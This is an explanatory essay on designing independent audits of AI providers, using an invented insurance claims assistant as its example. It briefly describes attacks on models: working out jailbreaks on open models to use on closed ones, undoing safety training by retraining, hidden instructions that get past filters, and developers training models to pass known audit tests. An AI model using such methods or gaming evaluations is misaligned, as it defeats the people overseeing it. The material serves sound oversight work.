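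Chance also limits how small a threshold can usefully be. *Auditing the Audit* (2026), which concerns checks on AI benchmarks, uses a cut-off of 2 percentage points with sets of 200 questions. The paper acknowledges that this is a practical choice, since chance could easily move a score near 50% by 7 points. An error rate near 5% varies less, but on 200 claims it could still move by about 3 points. To treat a difference of 1 point as material, the insurer would need about 1,900 test claims.

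### When a result lapses

AI providers change their systems far more often than most manufacturers change their products, so an audit result can become misleading within weeks. Brundage and colleagues propose that each result should name the conditions on which it depends, such as the model version and the safety settings, and should lose its status automatically when one of them changes. Information-security certificates and airline approvals already work partly in this way. For the claims assistant, the conditions might be these:

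| Event | What the auditor should check again |
|---|---|
| The developer replaces the model | Accuracy, especially on long policies |
| The software firm changes its instructions or filter | Accuracy and resistance to hidden instructions |
| The insurer uses the assistant for injury claims | Everything, because this is a new use |
| The insurer shortens or removes staff review | Whether anyone still catches wrong refusals |
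| A serious incident occurs | The control that failed, and similar ones |
| The expiry date arrives | Everything |

There is no agreed rule on how large a change must be before an audit's conclusion no longer applies. If every small update invalidated the conclusion, the software firm would either pay for constant audits or stop fixing minor faults. A reasonable compromise is to let the firm repeat an agreed set of tests after a small change and send the results to the auditor, who suspends the conclusion if the results are materially worse than before.

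### Whether early criteria do more harm than good

Manheim and colleagues argue that fixed audit standards for AI are harmful because they multiply, contradict one another and quickly become outdated. They cite ChatGPT, to which OpenAI added a new underlying model, image input and image generation in less than a year. A standard written for the first version would have covered little of the later product. In early 2023, outside programmers also began linking several copies of a model to carry out multi-step plans, a use that nobody had tested for because nobody had expected it. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that systems are still changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

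Early standards can also encourage companies to aim at the wrong thing. Once a test score becomes a requirement, companies have a reason to raise it even in ways that do not make the model safer.

This is a strong objection to fixing technical tests but a weak one to fixing rules about procedure. A set of biology questions might be useless within a year, but in five years it will still matter whether the developer tested each model before launch, who approved the launch and what they knew. A client can therefore keep the procedural criteria for several years and put a review date on every test and threshold. A drawback of waiting for better criteria is that many providers can choose their own in the meantime.

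Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent AI Audit Standards Board that would keep revising audit methods. They want it to hear from developers, auditors, regulators and the public, including people whom AI systems have harmed. Brundage and colleagues propose a more powerful non-profit body, modelled on the US board that oversees auditors of listed companies. Its standards would need government approval. It could inspect auditors' work, for example by having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a body that would handle accreditation and funding, on the grounds that companies currently evaluate themselves or choose their evaluators.

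A board would probably improve on fixed standards, but developers know the most about their models and would have good reason to seek influence over it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want many of its members to come from outside the AI and auditing industries. Frequent revisions would also make it harder to compare this year's audit with last year's. Governments may need years to pass the necessary laws, and until then customers, investors and insurers will have to set many of the criteria.

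### A scope for the claims assistant

The insurer and the software firm might agree on this scope:

> The auditor will examine Assistant 3.2 as the insurer used it for home claims of up to $50,000 between 4 November 2026 and 30 April 2027. The audit covers the software firm's tests, filter, change approvals and incident records, and the insurer's review of refusals. It does not cover how the developer trained or tested the model, and the auditor will list every statement by the developer that the conclusion depends on. The criteria are the firm's disclosure sheet, its contract with the insurer, and a limit of 5% on the share of policies in which the assistant misses an exclusion. This limit applies separately to policies of up to 60 pages and to longer ones, and the auditor will test at least 300 of each. The auditor will treat a finding as material if it is an error rate clearly above the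 limit, an undisclosed incident that changed a decision, or evidence that staff made more than 1% of refusals without opening the cited policy page. The conclusion lapses on 31 October 2027, or earlier if the firm changes the model, instructions or filter, or if the insurer uses the assistant for another kind of claim.

This is an application audit with a small governance audit of the software firm added. On the firm's own test results, the assistant would fail because of the long policies. The firm might therefore prefer this version:

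> The auditor will assess whether Assistant 3.2 met the 5% limit on missed exclusions on 4 November 2026, using the software firm's 540 test claims on policies of up to 60 pages.

The assistant would pass, with 4 misses in 540. The firm could then truthfully advertise that an independent auditor had checked the assistant's accuracy, even though the audit left out the long policies, the filter, the staff's review of refusals, and every change since the release date. The Center for Democracy & Technology warns that badly designed assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. The policyholder with the flooded kitchen would be worse off if the insurer relied on this audit.

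Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state what the auditor left out and why. In this case, one sentence such as "The firm did not provide claims on policies longer than 60 pages" would be enough to warn an insurer whose oldest policies run to 80 pages.

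## Choosing the auditor and keeping it independent

No single profession has all the skills needed to audit a frontier developer, and the company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor. An audit therefore needs several kinds of expertise and limits on the company's influence over the auditors. An experiment with pollution auditors in India suggests that changing how auditors are assigned and paid can make them much more truthful. Parts of this approach would be hard to copy in AI, which has few qualified auditors and few things they can simply measure.

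### Who could do the work

| Type of auditor | What it knows | What it lacks | Conflict to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firms | How to test a company's controls against stated rules, keep evidence and sign a conclusion | Experience of how frontier models behave and fail | Consulting work for the same client |
| Security assessors | How to break into networks and check ordinary security controls | Methods for AI-specific attacks, such as tampering with training data | Selling fixes for the weaknesses they find |
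| Specialist evaluators, many of them non-profits | How to test for dangerous abilities and get past safeguards | Practice in checking a company's compliance; enough staff | Reliance on developers for access and sometimes money |
| Government institutes | National-security risks, such as biological weapons | Availability to private customers; most publish little | Political pressure |
| University researchers | Test design and statistics | Audit procedure; secure premises | Research grants or job offers from developers |

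An accounting firm could easily find out whether the invented developer tested every release, but it would struggle to say whether the tests could have caught a dangerous model. A specialist evaluator could judge the tests but may never have traced a launch approval to the person who gave it. Desai (2026), whose firm sells AI assessments, makes the same distinction between technical and assurance skills in *Schellman CEO*, and says that neither kind qualifies someone to assess every aspect of an AI system.

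There are also few specialists. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that organisations dedicated to evaluating frontier AI safety employed only a few hundred people. Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, but METR had between 21 and 50. Demand is growing quickly. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI companies have agreed under the White House Accord to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. According to *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026), California and dozens of countries want compulsory audits.

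Firms can solve this by working together, as a consortium or with one firm subcontracting to others. For the invented developer, an accounting firm might lead the audit and examine launch approvals, while a security firm tries to gain access to the model's weights and a specialist evaluator repeats some of the capability tests. Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to take responsibility for the whole audit, including its scope and conclusions. The lead should also see the security firm's findings, even if the developer hired that firm separately. Otherwise each firm might assume the other had checked for tampering with the training data.

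A consortium of auditors is harder to coordinate than a single firm, exposes confidential material to more people and brings in every member's conflicts of interest. The lead firm may also sign off on a subcontractor's work without understanding it. Illinois requires the lead auditor to certify the results personally, and Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that similar signatures improved financial audits.

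### The missing profession in Illinois

In *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (The Korea Times, 2026), James and Chase Malackowski, who founded an AI assurance company, argue that Illinois requires an audit from "a profession that does not exist". The state has no licence or register for these auditors and no board to discipline them. The Malackowskis expect accounting firms to hire technical experts easily enough but struggle to fit that expertise into their methods. They add that specialist evaluators test models rather than certify compliance, and that many have research relationships with developers, which the Malackowskis call the one arrangement the law forbids.

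The Illinois General Assembly banned financial interests between auditor and developer, but its rules for auditors do not mention research relationships. An evaluator that has studied a developer's models but holds no stake in the company could probably still audit it.

Trade associations cited the same gap when opposing the bill. NetChoice (2026) told legislators that companies would have to hire auditors that do not exist or risk penalties of up to $3 million. It also criticized a ban on "unreasonable catastrophic risk" that is not in the enacted law. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, or CCIA (2026), asked the governor to veto the bill. It wanted Illinois to find out first whether credible auditors exist, what standards they would use and whether the state should license them. It praised Virginia and Connecticut for taking that approach.

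The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) calls the argument weak, because there is still time to develop methods before 2028 and the auditor has to judge only compliance, not adequacy. The center expects the law to create demand for auditors, and suggests that the state's emergency management agency publish non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves. The column in The Korea Times also treats the gap as normal. Underwriters Laboratories opened in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical products when electricity was new and burning down buildings, and a profession of financial auditors developed around the duty to be audited under the American securities laws of 1933 and 1934.

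The replies are persuasive on the simpler parts of the audit. Accountants already have general standards for checking whether a company complied with stated requirements, and listing missing tests requires no new science. The replies are less persuasive on the detailed assessment of internal controls that Illinois also requires, because nobody has agreed on what good controls at a frontier developer look like. The first reports will probably vary a great deal. But a study would not have solved that problem either, since firms have little reason to train AI auditors before anyone has to hire them.

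### How an auditor loses independence

An auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient this year, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. Limiting the share of an audit firm's income that comes from any one client is one safeguard. Brundage and colleagues note that other industries typically set this limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least seven equally large clients to stay under 15%, and there may be fewer than seven for all the audit firms to share. The firm could take on other kinds of client, or regulators could set a higher limit and accept that auditors would depend more on each client.

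A more thorough change is to have someone other than the developer pay. A regulator could collect a levy from all developers and pay auditors from the fund, but it would have to decide what each audit should cost. Insurers could pay, since they want an accurate estimate of the risks they cover, though they would care less about harms that their policies exclude. Customers could also pay, but their interests may change. As a customer, the invented insurer would want to find the claims assistant's errors before signing a contract, but it might prefer a clean report after reorganising its claims department around the assistant. Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular model because evidence is scarce, but they wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026.

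Side contracts can threaten an auditor's independence more than the audit fee does. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt, and the company went bankrupt in December 2001. An auditor in that position risks losing both incomes if it objects. If an AI auditor has also helped to design the developer's controls, it has to judge its own work. A client can require that the auditor sell the developer nothing else during the audit and for a period before it. This leaves fewer auditors to choose from, because the few firms that understand frontier models must choose between advising a developer and auditing it. Illinois bans a "financial interest" without defining the term, so it is unclear whether a consulting contract would count.

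Many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies they might examine. Excluding all of them could leave too few auditors, and former employees of a private company often can't sell their shares quickly. Brundage and colleagues would therefore bar only lead auditors from holding shares directly and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. A conflicted specialist could still influence the findings, but readers would know about the conflict.

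Free credits for using a model create a similar problem on a smaller scale. An auditor may need to send a model many thousands of requests, and if it cannot afford them without the credits, it would be reluctant to offend the developer. The auditor could pay for its own use and add the cost to its fee. Or the developer could commit to a fixed amount of free use before testing starts, and the auditor could publish that amount.

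Developers can shop for a lenient auditor without asking anyone to lie. Suppose a developer asks three firms how many launch records they would read, and hires the one that says ten rather than one that says fifty. Standard terms for access, independence and reporting make this harder by setting a minimum for every bidder, but they can also hold back an auditor with a better method. If a regulator assigned the auditor, the developer would have no choice of firm, but it might get one that doesn't know its technology or that it doesn't trust with its secrets.

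An auditor who wants a job at the developer may avoid embarrassing future colleagues, and one who has just left the developer may be reviewing a friend's decisions. The usual safeguard is a cooling-off period for moves in either direction. A long one would exclude many of the people who know most about frontier models, so Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees do narrow technical work under an independent lead. For example, a former engineer could explain the developer's filter logs but should not decide whether the filter was good enough.

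Evaluators have another reason to soften bad findings if the developer can refuse to let them test its next model. Illinois partly addresses this by giving the auditor a legal right to the necessary materials, but the developer still chooses its auditor for the following year. A contract could guarantee the auditor access to the next several models, whatever it finds. The developer would then have to share unreleased models even with an auditor that had criticized it, and would reasonably want an exception for one that leaked its secrets.

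Fear of a lawsuit could have the same effect as fear of losing access. A developer might sue over a finding that hurt its share price, and most auditors have far less money than the companies they examine. Brundage and colleagues propose limited legal protection for auditors who follow best practices, but warn against protection so broad that neither the developer nor the auditor is liable when someone is harmed.

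Some evaluators are instead suspected of being too hostile to AI companies. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI. An auditor with those worries might be stricter than the evidence justifies. Publishing an auditor's funders and affiliations helps readers judge this, and fixed criteria leave less room for the auditor's outlook to affect the result.

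### The Gujarat experiment

Some of the best evidence on these safeguards comes from pollution control. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996 the state had required many polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, who visited three times a year to measure its air and water pollution.

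Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the researchers estimated that doing the work properly at a textile factory cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements, even though the existing rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

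The researchers studied 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
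- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also made repeat checks at factories in the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

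The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Factories under it also polluted less than the others, by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts.

Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the factories in the new one. This is encouraging, because earlier research had suggested that auditors closely involved with a client find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. Changing the incentives made the firms more truthful, but not completely truthful. Under the new system, 39% of their particle readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

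The experiment can't show which part of the system mattered most, because every factory in it got all the parts. Duflo and colleagues found weaker evidence that the accuracy payments helped by themselves, and they argue that the parts depended on one another. If factories had kept choosing their own auditors, auditors known for leniency would still have won business. Without repeat checks, a factory could have bribed the auditor assigned to it. And if the fee had stayed at 24,000 rupees, honest auditors would have lost money.

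### How far the result carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors, but the conflict of interest is much the same in AI. The failure of Gujarat's old system should worry anyone who relies on certification alone. Illinois has even fewer safeguards in some respects, since it neither certifies auditors nor limits how many years they can audit the same developer.

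The most important difference is that pollution auditors measure quantities that someone else can measure again. Parts of an AI audit can also be repeated. A second auditor can count the releases that the developer failed to test, or rerun a test if the developer has kept the exact version of the model. But repeating an audit cannot establish whether a safety framework is strict enough, so a regulator could not easily pay auditors for accuracy on that question.

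AI also has too few companies to copy the experiment exactly. In its first year, Gujarat had 42 audit firms for hundreds of factories. With only five large developers, repeating 20% of audits would mean rechecking one developer a year. Repeating 20% of the work in every audit would make more sense, for example by rechecking a random fifth of the model tests and launch approvals. An authority could still assign auditors at random from a list of firms with the right skills and security, but the list might have only three or four names.

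Enforcement was also strong in Gujarat. In the year before the experiment, the regulator cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of the factories that later submitted audits, so owners had good reason to fear an accurate report. A frontier developer facing a $1 million fine might change little unless customers also reacted to the findings.

The experiment would probably work better for products such as the invented claims assistant, because many software firms could sell similar assistants and an auditor can count missed exclusions. A group of insurers could pay into a common fund, assign auditors to the firms at random for a fixed fee, and have senior adjusters recheck a fifth of the test claims. The insurers would need to agree on a definition of an error, and each would have to pay for audits of some products it does not use.

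### Overseeing the auditors

| Arrangement | Check before the auditor starts work | What can happen after a bad audit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public register, as in California's AB 1405 | The auditor registers | An agency investigates complaints and can remove the auditor | Incompetent auditors can register |
| Licensed verification organisations, similar to those that California will designate under SB 813 | Officials judge expertise and independence | Officials can suspend or remove the organisation | Officials need enough expertise to judge applicants |
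| Accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 | An accreditation body assesses competence and impartiality | The body can suspend or withdraw accreditation | It covers certificates for management systems, not tests of models |
| A body like the US audit regulator | Audit firms register and accept its standards | It inspects finished audits, imposes fines and can bar firms | It needs a new law, steady funding and scarce experts |

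A register is the quickest of these arrangements to set up, but it tells a customer the least.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. Accreditation under it would help the hypothetical insurer choose between two certifiers, but it would not show that either could find a dangerous ability in a frontier model. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate accreditation programme for frontier auditors, with a basic level and extra qualifications in subjects such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work, which would let university researchers gain experience and increase the supply of auditors.

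In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of listed companies. Congress created it after the scandals at Enron and other companies. Of the arrangements in the table, its inspections of finished audits are the most similar to Gujarat's repeat checks. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit version for AI, which could pay higher salaries than a government agency. It would have several sources of funding, and more than one government could appoint board members, so that no single government could control it.

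Even under this model, the original conflict remains because listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US securities regulator argued for making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not include the idea in the law that created the PCAOB. Regular changes would weaken long relationships between auditors and clients, but each new auditor would need time to learn how the company works.

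### Competition between verifiers

Licensing several private verifiers should increase the number of audits and encourage better methods, and it avoids relying on one firm's opinion. It may also lead verifiers to compete by being lenient. Suppose two verifiers can issue the same certificate, but one reads fifty launch records and the other reads ten. The second is cheaper and less likely to find a problem, so the first loses clients and may cut its own sample the following year. Gujarat's certified auditors competed in roughly this way.

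Credit ratings show a similar pattern. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake.

Customers will have difficulty telling strict verifiers from lenient ones when the certificates look the same. This weakens the argument that competition will reward verifiers with a reputation for strictness. A regulator could help by setting a minimum number of records that verifiers must examine and publishing how often repeat checks contradicted each verifier. Brundage and colleagues also want funders to support research on whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

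The danger grows with the value of the certificate. The presumption of reasonable care in the early draft of SB 813 would have made a lenient verifier very valuable to a developer. If legislators restore such a benefit, they should also stop developers from choosing their own verifiers. The licensing authority could assign verifiers, set their fees and give more work to those whose findings match the results of repeat audits.

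## Preparing the records and giving the auditor access

Even an independent auditor can examine only records that exist and that the provider agrees to show. Providers should therefore start keeping records before the period the audit will cover, and settle the terms of access before the auditor arrives. An auditor can check some claims just by testing the product. Checking most claims about how a company works requires documents and conversations with staff, and checking a few requires access to the model's internals.

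### Records to keep before anyone asks for them

Verma and colleagues find that many developers treat documentation as slow and optional, partly because their engineers work on several projects at once. Gaps in the records are hard to fill a year later. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists evidence that an auditor might request from a frontier developer and suggests how to test it. Several of its tests appear here, and most would also work at a smaller provider.

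| Record | What it should contain | How an auditor can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Register of models and versions | Every version, including those that only employees use, with dates and a digital fingerprint | Compare it with records of computing use; check that the tested and released versions have the same fingerprint |
| Test records | Version, date, test cases, settings, raw answers, name of the tester | Repeat a few tests |
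| Release decisions | The evidence considered, any objections, the named approver, the date | Look for releases that went ahead despite an unresolved objection, and for any that the company delayed or changed |
| Change log | Who changed the code, instructions or filters, and who approved it | Look for changes that nobody approved |
| Logs of use | Requests, answers, blocked attempts, the version in use | Follow a sample of complaints back to the log |
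| Incident file | Incidents and near misses, with causes and remedies | Check that the company made the promised repairs |

The fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from a file. If someone alters the model after the tests, the code changes.

Developers also have to keep logs long enough for investigations. Gomez and colleagues give an illustrative finding in which a developer's routine deletion removes key conversation data before anyone can investigate an incident. They suggest keeping flagged conversations for longer, for example 90 days.

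The invented software firm would have a similar problem. It deletes claim files after 30 days, but the audit proposed earlier covers almost six months, ending on 30 April. An auditor who arrived in early May would find hardly any files from before April. The insurer would still have the claims, drafts and decisions, but only the firm could show what text the model received and whether the filter blocked anything. The firm could keep a random 5% of the files, plus every disputed one, until the audit ends. It would first need the insurer's agreement, because it has promised to delete them all.

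### Internal audit and the board

The best-known procedure for auditing AI from the inside comes from Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. Most of them worked at Google. A team of employees, separate from the people who build the product, audits it before launch in five stages:

1. **Scoping:** the auditors review the product's purpose, the people it could harm and the principles it should meet.
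2. **Mapping:** they identify everyone involved, interview the engineers and start a list of ways the product could fail, a method borrowed from safety engineering.
3. **Artifact collection:** they gather design documents, model cards and descriptions of the data, and use a checklist to find what is missing.
4. **Testing:** they try to make the product fail, then rank each risk by likelihood and severity.
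5. **Reflection:** they compare the results with the company's principles and agree on repairs with the engineers. Leaders can then decide whether to launch.

Raji and colleagues call this work "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical". In their two hypothetical examples, the auditors might recommend training a photo booth's smile detector on more varied faces and cancelling a tool that screens families for child abuse. The auditors keep all the documents in a design history file, an idea from the medical-device industry, so that someone can later reconstruct the main decisions.

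When documents are missing, the auditors may require the product team to write them, or may write them themselves. This is better than leaving a gap, but a record written from memory is weaker evidence than one made at the time, so the provider should mark it as reconstructed. Auditors who write a record shouldn't be the only people to judge it.

Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share the company's interests. Their procedure also covers one product at a time, so it could miss a model that nobody submitted for review. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett proposes a permanent team that examines risk management across the whole company and reports to the board of directors. He uses a model that is common among listed companies. Product teams manage their own risks, specialists support and challenge them in areas such as security and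 compliance, and internal auditors check both groups. Schuett adds that the audit team could receive reports from whistleblowers. He concedes that the team would slow the company down, that senior managers could capture it, and that it would depend on individual auditors' ability to spot bad practice.

Gomez and colleagues describe how such a team might operate. The head of internal audit draws up a plan that puts the most effort into the largest risks, and the board approves it. Their sample plan allows 100 days to examine tests for dangerous hacking abilities and 80 for incident response. They recommend revising the plan during the year because a developer's risks can change within months. They favour employing the head of internal audit directly and hiring outside specialists when needed. A small software firm could hire an outside auditor for a few days each quarter and have them report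 to a director who doesn't run the product.

Executives can filter bad news if internal auditors report only to them. NEDonBoard's *Audit, risk and internal control* describes a British code under which the head of internal audit reports first to the chair of the board's audit committee and second to the chief executive. An older code for British financial firms, published by the Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors, lets internal auditors examine any part of a company, including the information that executives give the board. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI models is looser. According to ASIS International, it assigns risk oversight to the board or another independent body, but gives internal and external auditors a role only "if available".

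Suppose an AI developer's head of product tells a board committee that the company tests every release. The head of internal audit then reports that it tested only eleven of the last fourteen before release. A committee that heard only from the product team might approve the next launch on false information. The committee should also meet the head of internal audit without executives present, and record what it asked and decided. An outside auditor can then compare the minutes with the test records to see whether bad news reached the board and what the board did about it.

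A company can keep good minutes and still fail to act on known risks. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had risk registers and written incident policies in 2017 but failed to fix a known software flaw, which attackers then exploited.

### What each form of access can show

Researchers distinguish three kinds of access for auditors. Black-box access lets them send requests to the finished product and study the answers. White-box access lets them examine the model's internals, including its weights and the calculations that produce an answer. Outside-the-box access covers documents, staff and training records. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that queries alone are too weak for a rigorous audit. Several of them worked for Apollo Research, which evaluates models and would benefit from more access,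 but most of their argument rests on published technical results.

They argue first that nobody can try every input. If an auditor sends 3,000 typical requests and gets no harmful answers, the true failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, but a product that handles a million requests a day could still fail hundreds of times daily. Attackers also send atypical requests, which this test doesn't cover.

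Querying a system also doesn't show which part of it produced a response. If a product refuses a dangerous request, the auditor may not know whether the model refused or a filter blocked it, so the finding could stop being true when someone changes the filter. Asking the model for an explanation helps little, because models' explanations often don't match how they produced the answer. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

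An auditor with access to a model's internals can calculate how small changes to a request would affect the chance of a harmful answer, and use the results to search for a request that produces one. This is usually much faster than guessing. Casper and colleagues note that researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by calculating them on openly available models and then trying them on the closed ones. Auditors without access to the internals can use the same method, though it won't find every weakness.

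An auditor who can retrain a copy of the model can also look for dormant abilities. Researchers have almost entirely undone some models' safety training by retraining them on a few harmful examples. This matters most when customers may retrain the model or a thief might steal it. Studying a model's internals may even provide evidence that it lacks a fault. For example, if nothing inside a model indicates whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model is unlikely to flatter users according to their politics. In 2024 Casper and colleagues described such methods as promising but imperfect.

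Documents and training records help auditors find the causes of problems. Researchers who inspected widely used training datasets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked, and they could hardly have found it by querying a model. Auditors can also use a developer's own test results to see what the developer has already tried, and then test something else.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that every auditor should at least be able to query the system. Query results are direct evidence of what the system does, whereas a document may describe a procedure that nobody follows. An auditor can also use the same test on different companies' systems and repeat it cheaply after each update. But Cen and Alur accept that queries can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it follows good practice. They disagree with Casper and colleagues mainly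 about how often an auditor needs more than queries.

They propose treating the audit as a statistical test and deciding in advance who has to prove what. In the invented audit, the auditor tests the assistant on 300 long policies against a 5% limit on missed exclusions, which would allow 15 misses. If the auditor presumes that the assistant meets the limit, it would fail under the usual statistical standard only with about 22 misses or more. If the software firm has to prove that the assistant meets the limit, it passes only with about 8 or fewer. For counts in between, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. Once the client has decided that, the auditor can work out how much evidence, and therefore how much access, is needed to answer the question.

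| Question | Least access likely to answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the assistant miss exclusions in long policies? | Queries |
| Would the model follow hidden instructions if the filter failed? | Queries with the filter off |
| Do dangerous abilities survive the safety training? | Retraining a copy of the model |
| Did the developer test every release? | The version register and dated test records |
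| Do staff follow the launch procedure when they are busy? | Release records and private interviews |
| Did the training data contain illegal material? | The training data |

Partial access can still be useful. Gomez and colleagues describe how METR reviewed OpenAI's method for testing whether someone could retrain its open model gpt-oss-120b to be dangerous. METR worked from documents alone, so it could criticise the method but not confirm the results.

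### Protecting the provider's secrets

It is reasonable to worry that giving auditors access creates security risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020, although the count wasn't limited to auditors. But Casper and colleagues argue that, with good precautions, auditors could pose no more risk than employees, whom rival developers regularly try to recruit.

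**Confidentiality agreements** make an auditor liable for leaks. They should cover the provider's secrets but leave the auditor free to report the conclusion, the method and any requests the provider refused. If the provider can veto the wording of a finding, readers can't treat the report as independent.

**On-site reading rooms** keep documents in the building. Homewood and colleagues suggest checking items in and out and escorting visitors. The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors work on site at nuclear facilities, so on-site access can work for very sensitive material. However, an escort shouldn't sit in on interviews, because few employees will describe a broken rule in front of a colleague.

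**Limits on notes and copies**, which Illinois law allows, become a problem when they prevent the auditor from supporting a finding. To avoid this, the auditor could leave their working papers in an encrypted folder at the provider's office and take with them the only key and the folder's digital fingerprint. In a dispute, they could return to the papers and show that nobody had altered them.

**Secure computing environments** let auditors work on sensitive files without taking them away. Gomez and colleagues describe a virtual desktop with no clipboard or screen capture and a log of everything the auditor does. Brundage and colleagues also want to stop the company from watching the tests, since it could otherwise train its model to pass them. These aims conflict because a full log would include the test questions. One compromise lets the company inspect whatever leaves the environment, while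 a neutral party holds the full log and opens it only if someone suspects a leak.

A developer can also let auditors run calculations on a model remotely without copying its weights. But a skilled person could reconstruct the weights from some results, so someone must settle disputes about particular requests. Limiting the number of queries reduces this danger, and Apollo Research accepted such limits when it examined the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models. But if the limit is too low, the auditor can't finish. At 500 queries a day, a test of 3,000 questions takes six days, but a search for attacks that needs 100,000 queries takes 200 days.

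Splitting the audit team limits how much each person knows. Generalists might read policies and minutes, while a few specialists examine weights and successful attacks. The lead auditor must still be able to connect their findings. Suppose a specialist knows that a model failed a test on 1 March, and a generalist knows that a manager approved its launch on 3 March. The lead auditor needs both dates to see that the approval came after the failure, even if they never see the test questions.

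Summaries may be the only option for the most dangerous material. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could prepare them. A summary written by the developer is just another disclosure, so the auditor should pick some originals at random and have one cleared specialist compare them with the summary. If AI writes the summary, the auditor should choose the instructions and test them first on documents the auditor already knows. If no outsider may see any originals, the auditor should report that part as the developer's own statement.

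### What the claims assistant's auditor should request

The auditor should ask for complete lists and choose the samples from them, because a provider that chooses the samples can leave out its worst cases. In the invented audit, the developer hasn't agreed to take part, so the auditor can query its model only through the assistant. The software firm can give the auditor access to everything it built itself.

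| Request | From | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Register of assistant and model versions, with dates | Software firm | Confirm that version 3.2 ran on the same model throughout the period |
| A private copy of the assistant, with the filter on and off | Software firm | Find out whether the model resists hidden instructions without help |
| The 600 test claims, the adjusters' decisions and the scoring rule | Software firm | Repeat the firm's tests |
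| A list of all claims in the period, with policy lengths | Insurer | Choose at least 300 shorter policies and 300 longer ones |
| Every change to the instructions and filter, with approvals | Software firm | Check that a second engineer approved each one |
| The 12 attacks that got past the filter | Software firm | Check whether they still work |
| Incident file and complaints | Both | Look for incidents that the firm didn't disclose |
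| Times at which staff opened the cited policy page | Insurer | Count refusals that staff made without reading it |
| Private interviews with engineers and claims handlers | Both | Learn whether people follow the procedures |
| The developer's notices and written answers | Software firm | List what the auditor took on trust |

### When the provider says no

Some refusals are justified. The firm might refuse to email the 12 attacks but let the auditor read them on site, and the audit would lose nothing. The auditor should record every refusal, with the date, the person who refused, the reason, any alternative offered, the check that became impossible and the effect on the conclusion. An entry might read:

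> On 12 May 2027, we asked to interview two engineers privately. The head of product refused without giving a reason, but offered interviews with a manager present. We appealed to the chief executive, who upheld the refusal on 14 May. We accepted the offer but gave little weight to the engineers' statement that nobody skips approvals. We then checked all 40 changes instead of a sample of 10. We based our conclusion on approvals on the change log alone.

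Brundage and colleagues recommend quick appeals and independent mediation. If a company still refuses without an adequate reason, they want the auditor to assume that the missing evidence would have been unfavourable (an adverse inference). Under the more cautious international standards for financial audits, an auditor who can't get enough evidence qualifies the opinion or declines to give one.

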